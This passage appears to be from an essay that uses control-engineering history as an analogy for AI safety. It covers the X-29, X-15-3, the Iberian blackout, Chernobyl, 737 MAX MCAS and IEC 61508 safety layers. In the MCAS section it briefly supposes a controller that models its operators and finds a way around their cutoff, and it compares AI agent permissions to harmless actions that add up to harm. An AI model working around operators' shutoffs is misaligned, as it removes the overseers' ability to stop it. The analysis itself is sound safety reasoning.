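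The X-29 aircraft had an unstable mode that grew at up to 6 radians per second in some flight conditions. Stein lists control-loop bandwidths of about 120 radians per second for the sensors, 100 for the airflow, 70 for the actuators and only 30 to 40 for the computers, which updated their commands 80 times a second. The fuselage began to bend at about 40 radians per second, a frequency that shifted with fuel and manoeuvres. The usable bandwidth was therefore about 40 radians per second.

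The designers also wanted good control up to 3 radians per second, which adds to the cost. For the shape of sensitivity curve that Stein assumes, the lowest possible peak satisfies

ln *S* = (π × 6 + 3)/40 ≈ 0.55

which gives a peak of about 1.7. A standard formula converts this into a phase margin of about 34 degrees. Stein's more realistic version of the loop reached 35 degrees, while the military specification required 45. By the same formula, 45 degrees would have required a bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, or an unstable mode growing at no more than about 2.5.

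Several teams had worked on the controller with the automated design methods of the time. These methods hid the limit, and the teams agreed that it was real only late, after heated arguments. They never found an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew on a waiver. The margins engineers then measured in flight closely matched the curve that Stein derived from Bode's integral.

The X-29's designers had a good model and knew where it stopped being accurate, but they lacked room for error. Stein's later rule of thumb was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate of the instability, and the X-29's was less than seven times that rate.

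### Optimal controllers, adaptive controllers and their assumptions

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best controller for a given model. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method, the engineer supplies a linear model, a description of the random noise, and a penalty for errors and control effort, then calculates the controller with the lowest average penalty. If the controller can measure the whole state, it has generous guaranteed margins, including a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. Usually, though, it can measure only part of the state and has to estimate the rest.

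John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) showed that no guaranteed margins survive this estimation. Its entire abstract is "There are none." Doyle's example plant has two identical unstable stages in series. The designer chooses two numbers, one for how heavily to penalize errors and one for how strong the disturbances are relative to the sensor noise. If both are 60, the optimal loop becomes unstable when the actuator is 1% stronger than the model assumes, or about 7% weaker. Larger numbers shrink the tolerance further.

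Many LQG controllers have good margins, which an engineer can check, but Doyle showed that the method does not guarantee them. LQG optimizes the controller for a given model without accounting for how the real plant may differ from it. Control theorists responded with robust control, in which the designer also specifies how wrong the model may be and looks for a controller that works across that whole range.

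In adaptive control, the controller adjusts its own settings as it runs, so the designer needs to know less about the plant in advance. By about 1980, theorists had proved that several such schemes were stable. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Stein tested the assumptions behind those proofs in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). The proofs assumed that the designer knew the form of the plant's equations, but not necessarily its parameters. In the paper's best-known example, the designer models the plant as a single slow lag, but the real plant also has a fast, well-damped response that most engineers would ignore. A small constant disturbance, or a sine wave at the wrong frequency, makes the controller's gains drift upwards until they excite the neglected response and the loop becomes unstable.

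Later adaptive schemes add damping to the adjustment to prevent this kind of drift, but the underlying conflict remains, according to the NASA researcher Nguyen in *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*. An aircraft with structural damage needs fast adaptation, but fast adaptation can cause high-frequency oscillations that excite dynamics the model omits. Nguyen also says that certification is a problem, because engineers usually justify a flight controller partly by showing that it has enough gain and phase margin, and they had no standard tool for calculating these margins for nonlinear adaptive control.

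### The loss of X-15-3

According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), the only fatal crash of an aircraft with an adaptive flight controller happened on 15 November 1967. It killed Major Michael Adams, who was flying the third X-15.

The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, and its control surfaces worked very differently at the two extremes. On the first two airframes, the pilot selected the controller gains. The third had Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive controller that raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. NASA considered it an advantage that the design did not need accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics. The method gave up most of the usual gain margin and relied on the gain adjustment instead.

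This worked well for most of 65 flights, and pilots preferred the MH-96 outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. But NASA found that the gain was often away from its intended value. Electrical noise could drive it too low, because the circuit that set the gain responded to noise as if it were oscillation. Large commands could drive it too high, by saturating the electronics and masking the oscillation that should have brought it down. The tail surfaces then swung back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, in a self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so if controlling one used all their available speed, the pilot could lose control of the other. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

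Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for a computer and instruments. He then switched his main attitude display to a mode pilots used only occasionally, and the aircraft slowly began to yaw to the right. He later reported that the pitch and roll dampers had disengaged. The ground controller kept telling him he was in good shape, the last time 36 seconds before Adams said he was in a spin.

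The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up.

Dydek's thesis attributes the crash to a controller with "unproven stability properties". To test this, Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path and went into a spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller whose stability they could prove with a Lyapunov function, and the aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault. They conclude that with such a controller the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe "without a single exception".

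The simulation cannot support that conclusion. The 80% loss was an assumption, and the paper says it relied on the radio transcript because no flight recordings of the crash were available. NASA's later analysts had telemetry from the flight. In the simulation, a PID controller tuned by the Ziegler–Nichols rules replaced the pilot. It always knew the aircraft's height and speed, while Adams was working with faulty instruments and a display in an unusual mode. With the simulated MH-96, the aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas the real aircraft did. The description of the actuators limits the surfaces' movement to 30 degrees either way but gives no limit on their speed, although the speed limit was central to the real limit cycle. The later *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) is more careful in its abstract, which says the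 controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

Barshi and colleagues conclude instead that the accident began with arcing in the experiment, which nobody had tested for flight conditions. Management had not required such tests because it did not consider the equipment critical to flight. Barshi and colleagues add that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance and very likely could not recognize the problem. They also conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also point to failures in the electrical power and the instruments, and to oversights in the cockpit interface design.

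However, NASA's analysts largely agree with Dydek and colleagues about the final seconds. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the MH-96 induced the limit cycle and that the resulting loads destroyed the aircraft. They list the controller's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. They think the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he changed to manual control, as he was supposed to.

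A better controller might therefore have given Adams a chance to pull out of the dive, but it is much less clear that it would have prevented the spin. A stability proof assumes that the controller receives correct measurements and carries out its equations, and an electrical fault can break both assumptions at once. The flight record can't settle the controller's role in the crash. X-15-3 made 65 of the 199 flights, so it would have had about a one-in-three chance of suffering the only fatal crash even if every flight had been equally risky.

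### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

An electricity grid contains thousands of controllers and protective devices, and engineers understand most of them well. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the collapse as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage and finds no single root cause.

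The mechanism depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the supply and the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines without doing useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines add to the surplus, while generators can absorb some of it. Many conventional power stations adjust how much they absorb as the voltage changes. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the useful power they produced, whatever the voltage. EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, notes that Spain had long required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this ability.

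This arrangement made disconnections dangerous. When the voltage rose too high, protective devices disconnected generators to save the equipment. Those generators then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts. Two seconds later the Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic defence plans cut off customers, which can help when the frequency falls but also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

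Each disconnection made sense for the equipment concerned, but together they formed a feedback loop that amplified the original disturbance. The rules also left little margin between normal operation and disconnection. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could already switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, which left no margin at the lower setting.

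ENTSO-E found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Some conventional generators also fell short of a rule that their reactive power should match its target at least 75% of the time. But the rule did not specify how quickly they should respond to a change in voltage, so even full compliance would not have guaranteed a fast response. Operators had equipment that could absorb more reactive power, but they had to connect it by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of its capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest before the system failed.

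Grid engineers already had models of lines, generators and reactive power, and ENTSO-E says that solutions were technically feasible. But they had not allowed enough for many devices acting on the same voltage within seconds, including household solar panels too small for operators to track individually. Testing each generator separately would not have revealed the problem.

### Known models or wide margins

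Industrial control loops in the last century were generally safe even though almost nobody had models of them, which suggests that accurate models are not the main reason controllers are safe. These loops did have margins. For a controller with only a proportional term, Ziegler and Nichols recommended half the gain at which the loop oscillates steadily. This gives a gain margin of two, or about 6 decibels, which is also what the military specification required of the X-29. The X-29's designers had excellent equations but still needed a waiver from that requirement.

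Models matter most when engineers cannot use trial and error on the plant, as with the X-29. Engineers used the X-29 model to design a controller and to determine how little error that controller could tolerate. The second use is the one relevant to safety, and it depends on knowing where the model stops being reliable.

"Models with known error and wide margins" therefore describes what engineers had better than "known models" does. But a margin covers only the kinds of error that someone has thought to measure. The X-15's engineers knew about the limit cycle and had worked to reduce it, but a phase margin does not account for an untested experiment that disturbs both the controller and the pilot's instruments. Spain's grid had a voltage limit and a disconnection threshold that could each look reasonable if no one checked the gap between them.

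## Limited actuator authority, and plants that are safe without control

A stability margin protects against moderate errors in a model. A limit on the actuator caps what the controller can do to the plant, so it can also protect against a controller that is completely wrong, for instance because a sensor has failed. Engineers call this cap the controller's authority. It has a size (how far the actuator can move), a rate (how fast it can move) and a duration (how long or how often the controller may keep moving it).

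Many helicopters have a stability augmentation system, which makes small corrections on top of the pilot's own. Designers typically give it about a tenth of the range of the controls, so the pilot can still use the rest if it jams at one extreme. Designers of many aircraft also limit the force of the autopilot's motors so that a pilot can overpower them by pushing on the controls. US certification guidance assumes that a pilot in climb or cruise takes at least three seconds to start correcting an autopilot failure after noticing it. The limits therefore have to keep the aircraft safe for at least that long.

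Envelope protection limits the aircraft's motion rather than the actuator's movement. In normal operation, an A320's computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. The computers can use the full range of the control surfaces to enforce these limits, so the protection is no more reliable than the sensors that supply its data.

### The same limit on two pendulums

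Suppose the motor of the 1-metre pendulum can add at most 1 radian per second squared to its angular acceleration, in either direction. Near upright, whether the motor can still save the pendulum depends on one combination of tilt and speed:

*z* = θ + ω/3.13

Here 3.13 is the square root of 9.81, the rate at which a small tilt grows. The equation of motion gives the rate of change of *z* as

3.13*z* + *u*/3.13

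The first term comes from gravity and increases with *z*. The second comes from the motor and cannot exceed 0.32. The gravity term reaches that limit when *z* is 0.102 radians, or about 5.8 degrees. Beyond that angle, *z* keeps growing whatever the controller does.

A pendulum at rest 5 degrees from upright is therefore recoverable. If it is at the same angle but moving outwards at 6 degrees per second, *z* is about 6.9 degrees and the pendulum cannot be recovered.

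If the same pendulum hangs below the same motor, gravity pulls it back towards its resting point, and a constant motor fault, even at full power, shifts that point by at most about 5.8 degrees. This is also the largest tilt the controller can correct when the pendulum is upright, because in both cases it is the angle at which gravity balances the motor at full power.

A motor that can reverse can swing the pendulum higher by always pushing in the direction it is already moving. Each swing is then nearly 12 degrees larger than the last, and about ten pushes would carry a frictionless pendulum over the top. Limiting the size of each push doesn't prevent this, so engineers also need to consider the effect of repeated pushes.

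### Stein's three facts about unstable plants

In his lecture, Stein lists three basic facts about open-loop unstable plants. One is that they are measurably harder to control than stable ones. This follows from Bode's integral.

Another is that their controllers are "operationally critical". If the controller of an unstable aircraft fails, he writes, "you eject or you die". Even very good electronic equipment fails about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so designers install several channels and use the majority output. This method needs 2*f* + 1 channels to survive *f* failures. If three channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail in the same hour only about once in 33 million hours.

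Identical channels are not fully independent because they can share a design flaw, as the Gripen's did. To reduce this risk, the A320 uses two makes of microprocessor, with software that different teams wrote in different languages. But dissimilar channels are harder to compare, since their outputs differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. Stein adds that some control laws, including adaptive ones, can drift apart in separate channels until their disagreement exceeds any fixed threshold.

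A feedback loop around an unstable plant is only locally stable, meaning that it recovers from small disturbances but not from every starting state. Stein's proof sketch generalizes the pendulum calculation. An unstable linear plant has a direction in which its state moves away from equilibrium without any input, and it moves faster the further it has gone. A bounded control signal can oppose this motion only up to a fixed amount. If the plant starts far enough out, the signal is too weak to turn it back, and the shortfall grows as the plant moves further away. Stein notes that the argument also holds when the limit is on how fast the actuator can move.

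A controller may not use all the authority it has. Glattfelder and Schaufelberger (2005), in *Antiwindup and Override Control for Exponentially Unstable Systems with Actuator Constraints*, simulated an inverted pendulum on a slider, with an actuator that could exert at most 1 unit of force. That is enough to hold the pendulum against a steady sideways load of almost 1 unit. With a standard controller, though, the pendulum stayed up under a suddenly applied load only if the load was no more than 0.575. A redesigned controller that gave balancing priority over reaching the set speed kept it up under a load of 0.90. For a stable plant with otherwise matching dynamics, their stability test allowed the standard controller's demands to exceed the actuator's range by any amount.

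A low-gain controller can avoid hitting actuator limits. Braslavsky and Middleton, in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*, call this approach useful for stable plants but warn that it causes sensitivity problems in unstable ones. They propose switching between two controllers, one that makes full use of the actuator when the plant is far from its target and an ordinary linear one when it is near. This achieves the largest possible region of attraction, but the actuator's limits still determine its size.

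### The Gripen and the speed of its control surfaces

The Gripen's instability grew about half as fast as the X-29's, so balancing it was roughly like balancing the 1-metre pendulum. Both Gripen crashes involved the rate limit on the control surfaces, which can make a loop unstable by adding lag.

To follow a sinusoidal command, a control surface needs a top speed of at least the command's amplitude times its angular frequency. If the command requires more speed than the surface has, the surface moves at its top speed in one direction and then the other, and falls behind. When the command requires twice the available speed, the lag works out to about 38 degrees of phase, which is more than the X-29's entire phase margin.

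A loop can therefore be stable for small commands and unstable for large ones. Stein simulated the X-29 with rate limits and found that the change was abrupt. Small commands gave a stable response, larger ones saturated the actuators, and commands only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge. Gentle test flights might give little warning of the instability.

After the first crash, Stein argued that redesigning the Gripen's control laws for a lower bandwidth would help with rate limits. But he said the improvement "will necessarily be limited", because Bode's integral implies that the controller would also perform worse. The first redesign did not prevent the second crash, but the next one succeeded. A prototype of the American F-22 fighter also went into unstable oscillations in 1992 and narrowly escaped destruction, according to Stein.

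Tighter actuator limits would have made these aircraft less safe, because the controller required the actuators to move faster than they could.

### Chernobyl

Nuclear reactors can resemble either pendulum. *A Nuclear Reactor* (Reisch, 2007) describes the equations of a chain reaction as inherently unstable, but says that commonly used reactors have their own stabilizing effects from the fuel and the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons.

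At Chernobyl the moderator was graphite, and the cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons, so when more of the water boiled, the reaction sped up and boiled still more. At normal power other effects outweighed this one, but on the night of the accident they did not. Stein estimates from the final rise in power that the instability grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, which means it doubled in less than half a second.

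The control rods took 18 seconds to enter the core fully. They also had a worse fault, which an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described in 1992 when it revised its first report on the accident. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, with water beneath it when the rod was fully withdrawn. As the rod began to fall, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core and sped up the reaction there, so an emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power.

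Xenon, which absorbs neutrons, had built up in the reactor, so the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep it running. With the rods that far out, inserting them would at first do little good or cause harm. Withdrawing them had also strengthened the effect of steam on the reaction. The operators could not easily see how serious this was, because the instruments for calculating how much control the rods still provided were about 50 metres from the control desk, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes.

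Nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. The IAEA thinks that steam from a falling coolant flow contributed and that inserting the rods was probably decisive. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputes part of the technical account in Nuclear Engineering International, denying that a high coolant flow had caused the water to start boiling at the very bottom of the core.

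The IAEA's revised report also contradicts parts of Stein's account. It found that no rule in 1986 forbade sustained operation at low power, and that belief in such a rule came from oral statements by Soviet experts. Procedures also allowed the operators to block the signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped. Leaving that signal active might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, although Stein thought the disabled shutdown circuits would have saved the plant. The IAEA still criticizes the operators for changing the test on the spot and starting it at 200 megawatts, well below the planned power.

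However, Stein's main criticism of the design still holds. The designers relied on people to keep the reactor out of conditions in which the rods could not control it. The explosion killed two workers that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

The IAEA lists the changes that the Soviet authorities reported making afterwards to reactors of the same type. Engineers gave the controls more authority by replacing the rods, cutting the insertion time to 12 seconds and adding a separate emergency system that acts in under 2.5 seconds. They also made the plant less unstable by changing the fuel and installing fixed absorbers, which weakened the effect of steam.

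### How the 737 MAX's authority grew

In the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, the controller had too much authority over an aircraft that could fly without it. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. This would have made the control column feel too light to meet US rules as the aircraft approached a stall.

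Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, and it worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. The original design could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees of the 4.2 degrees available in the nose-down direction. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a movement of 0.6 degrees took about two seconds and one of 2.5 degrees took about nine.

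In practice, MCAS could move the stabilizer much further than 2.5 degrees. According to the US regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from its current position. If a pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switches, MCAS reset when the pilot released them and could push the nose down again five seconds later. Two full movements without correction were enough to bring the stabilizer to its nose-down limit.

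MCAS also used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two disagreed, but according to the FAA it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The recorded trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75, but could not stop the descent. All 189 people on board died.

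A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations, they turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could handle it, which was a poor inference because the next crew had not managed to.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the second crash. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew used the cutout switches, but the stabilizer was already pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The flight recorder shows brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were back on.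 MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two accidents to 346.

### Why Boeing underestimated the hazard

Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one, the next grade up, only once in 10 million. Because of the lower grade, Boeing also did not have to do the detailed failure analyses that could have shown how much depended on a single sensor.

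The sensors were quite reliable. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, the 737 fleet had 25 activations of the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, during or shortly after take-off. Most came from faulty angle-of-attack readings. That rate, roughly one per 10 million hours, is far below the rate allowed for a failure graded as major, so a single sensor seemed acceptable. But the grade was wrong because it underestimated what would happen when a sensor failed.

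That grade depended on assumptions about pilots. The NTSB reports that Boeing expected them to recognize the unwanted movement easily, counter it without unusual skill or strength, re-trim the aircraft immediately and follow memorized procedures. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. So its test pilots didn't have to cope with the stick shaker and conflicting speed and altitude readings, which the accident crews faced along with the stabilizer movement.

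After Boeing raised the limit, according to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator and left its grade unchanged, but other investigators found that no simulator test had included the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would correct each one. But the flight manual did not mention MCAS, so airline pilots had no particular reason to expect it.

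Under the redesign that the FAA approved, MCAS uses both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It must also stop while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone, whereas the old limit was set in degrees per command. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

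### Controllers with only one way to act

According to one rival explanation, controllers are safe because each can act only through its own actuator and cannot model or resist its operators. MCAS largely fits that description, since it had no model of the pilots and no way to turn the electric trim back on. When the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight left the cutout switches off, MCAS could no longer move the trim.

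But the accidents show that a controller can be dangerous even if it has only one way to act. MCAS contributed to 346 deaths by moving only the stabilizer. Chernobyl's control rods only moved in and out of the core, yet the accident spread radioactive material over many parts of Europe. A thermostat is safer than a reactor's power controller mainly because the furnace it controls is less dangerous.

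A controller can also overpower its operators without a model of them. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted electric nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. MCAS therefore kept undoing the crews' corrections, although it was responding only to a faulty sensor and a timer. Overriding the pilot is not always dangerous, since envelope protection does it on purpose.

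MCAS could not find another way to move the stabilizer after the crew had cut off the trim. A system that could plan around obstacles and had a model of its operators might find one. The single-actuator explanation therefore accounts better for why operators can stop a faulty controller than for why controllers seldom cause accidents.

It is also hard to test, because almost no controllers can work around their operators. Predictive controllers in refineries are the closest comparison, but they model only the process, not the operators, who often switch them off.

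### When a limit is enough

An engineer can test an authority limit by assuming that the actuator sticks in the worst position it can reach, or repeats the worst sequence of movements the limit allows, and that nobody responds for a stated time. If the plant stays safe, the limit protects it even when the controller is completely wrong. A heating system passes if the house stays below a dangerous temperature with the furnace stuck on. The original MCAS would have failed this test, because repeated commands could move the stabilizer further than the pilots could counter with the column.

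A weak motor doesn't make an upright pendulum safe, because the pendulum falls over even if the motor does nothing. Limited authority can therefore help explain why thermostats, many process loops and helicopter stability augmentation are safe, if the plant settles by itself or a person can control it without help. It can't explain why the X-29 flew safely, because that aircraft's controller had to work throughout the flight and needed enough authority to stabilize the aircraft.

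Choosing a safe limit also requires knowing what the permitted movements can add up to. Boeing could calculate what 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement would do to the aircraft, but it misjudged how often pilots would let that movement accumulate. Setting permissions for an AI agent poses a similar problem, because individually harmless actions may be harmful in combination.

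## IEC 61508: protection that does not rely on the controller

Many controllers cannot do their job without enough authority to cause harm. A heater that can bring a chemical reactor up to temperature quickly can usually overheat it too, and limiting the heater enough to prevent this could make it useless. Process engineers therefore add protection layers, which are separate safeguards, such as a relief valve or an automatic shutdown, that work even if the controller fails.

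IEC 61508 is the general standard for safeguards that use electronics or software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998, and a sister standard, IEC 61511, adapts it to process plants. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a Norwegian university text, describes earlier doubts about using software in safety systems. Until the 1980s, shutdown systems used electromechanical relays, which engineers found easy to understand and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists questioned whether they belonged in safety systems, because software faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them and a program was easier to change than wiring. IEC 61508 set out how to use software for safety despite these concerns.

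### From a hazard to a safety function

The standard divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning. Engineers begin with the equipment under control, such as a reactor vessel with its heater and pipes. They leave out the safety systems at first because they need to know how dangerous the equipment would be without them.

A team then looks for hazards, often in a workshop called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team goes through the plant piece by piece and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose too high. It estimates how often each hazardous event would occur and how bad it would be, then compares that risk with the level the company or regulator will accept. The gap is the required risk reduction.

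Engineers divide the required risk reduction among the safeguards. Relief valves and containment walls provide some of it, and one or more safety functions provide the rest. A safety function is a specific action that the electronic equipment must carry out, such as closing the feed valve within three seconds if the pressure passes 12 bar. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 based on how rarely it may fail.

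| SIL | Function needed less than once a year: chance of failure each time | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lowest failure rate in the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years. Nobody may claim a better figure for a single system. Lundteigen notes that some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it, while railway signalling relies on it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, for example, that on the Copenhagen Metro the functions that keep trains apart and control their speed are SIL 4, and the doors are SIL 3.

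The SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. Manufacturers sell sensors and logic units with SIL certificates, but a certified sensor wired to an unreliable valve can't provide a reliable shutdown. The SIL also determines how much redundancy the hardware needs and how rigorously programmers must develop the software. After installation, engineers check the complete function at the plant. The owner then has to test and maintain it, often for 10 to 30 years, and engineers must return to the appropriate earlier phase for any modification.

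### A worked example

Suppose a controller regulates the pressure in a reactor vessel and fails dangerously once in ten years. A relief valve should then open, but it sticks one time in fifty. Together they would allow a rupture at a rate of

0.1 per year × 1/50 = 0.002 per year

or once in 500 years. If the tolerable rate is once in 100,000 years, the plant needs a further reduction by a factor of 200. An automatic shutdown must provide it, so the shutdown may fail at most 5 times in 1,000 demands, which is SIL 2. Without the relief valve, it could fail only once in 10,000 demands, at the most demanding edge of SIL 3.

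Whether the shutdown meets its target depends heavily on testing. A shutdown system is idle nearly all the time, so a valve can seize without anyone noticing. If the system develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and technicians test it every year, a fault lasts about six months before they find it. The shutdown is then out of action 0.5% of the time, which just meets the target of 5 in 1,000. Testing every two years doubles that to 1%, and the function is no longer SIL 2. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggests a test interval about ten times shorter than the average time between demands, which here also means testing once a year.

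### How little credit the controller gets

As HSE's guidance recommends, this calculation includes the controller only as a cause of accidents, not as a safeguard against them. The guidance also limits the reliability that a company may assume for an ordinary controller to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A company that wants to claim a better figure has to treat the controller as a safety system and develop it accordingly.

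The controller in the example, at one failure in ten years, is already close to this limit. Even with the best controller it could buy, the company could claim only one failure in 11 years. The shutdown would then be allowed to fail 5.7 times in 1,000 demands instead of 5, so it would still have to be SIL 2. A Lyapunov proof for the pressure loop would not change the calculation.

Controllers can also prevent accidents that something else starts, for example by increasing the cooling when a pump fails. IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for this to a factor of ten, and HSE uses the same figure. A controller that catches 999 such upsets in 1,000 is therefore treated as if it caught nine in ten. An operator who responds to an alarm is typically credited with a factor of ten as well, or 100 at best.

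These rules help to explain how process plants could have so many badly tuned loops and so few major accidents. Engineers designed the protection assuming that the loops would fail. Controller quality still matters because it determines how often the plant needs its other safeguards. If poor tuning made the pressure run away once a year instead of once in ten years, the rupture rate would also rise tenfold, to once in 10,000 years. HSE therefore expects companies to check that the control system does not trigger the protection more often than the protection's designers assumed.

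### Independence and safe states

Multiplying the three numbers is valid only if the controller, relief valve and shutdown fail independently. Suppose the controller and the shutdown read the same pressure sensor, and this sensor causes one in ten of the controller's failures. The sensor reads low once in 100 years, and when it does, the controller raises the pressure and the shutdown does not trip. Only the relief valve can then prevent a rupture, so this fault alone would cause one once in 5,000 years, 20 times the tolerable rate. For this reason, HSE recommends separating sensors, cables and power supplies, and sometimes using different technologies or manufacturers. It also prefers simple solutions to complex ones.

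A shutdown also needs a safe state to put the plant in. Engineers often hold a valve open with compressed air and fit a spring that closes it, so that losing the air or the control signal stops the flow. A broken wire then interrupts production but doesn't leave the plant unprotected. This works well if the plant is safe once the flow has stopped.

Some chemical reactions generate their own heat and can run away even after the feed stops. They may need cooling, stirring or a chemical inhibitor to stay safe, and HSE warns that losing any one of these can start an accident. Protection then depends on power and pumps continuing to work. In the Iberian blackout, disconnecting was the safe state for each generator but made the grid less safe. An unstable aircraft in flight has no safe state without its controller.

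IEC 61508 covers such cases in the right-hand column of the table, which applies to functions that must work continuously. The controller is then a safety system and has to meet the hourly target by itself. Separate protection layers can therefore explain why many process plants, which engineers can shut down, are safe, but not why the X-29 is.

### Failures that the numbers leave out

The failure rates in the example describe random failures, such as a spring that breaks or a valve that corrodes. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a company with hundreds of similar valves can measure how often they stick. Redundancy and regular testing reduce the risk.

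A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or procedure, and it happens again whenever the same conditions return. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are of this kind. Suppose the engineers set a shutdown to act at 150°C, but the reactor's contents decompose at 140°C. The shutdown will fail every time, and so will any identical backup. The yearly test won't reveal the mistake, because the technicians will confirm that the system acts at 150°C, as specified.

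Even a small chance of such a mistake can add more risk than hardware failures do. If there is a 1% chance that the specification makes the shutdown useless, the expected rupture rate in the example rises to about 3 in 100,000 years, three times the target. Better valves could reduce that rate by only about a third.

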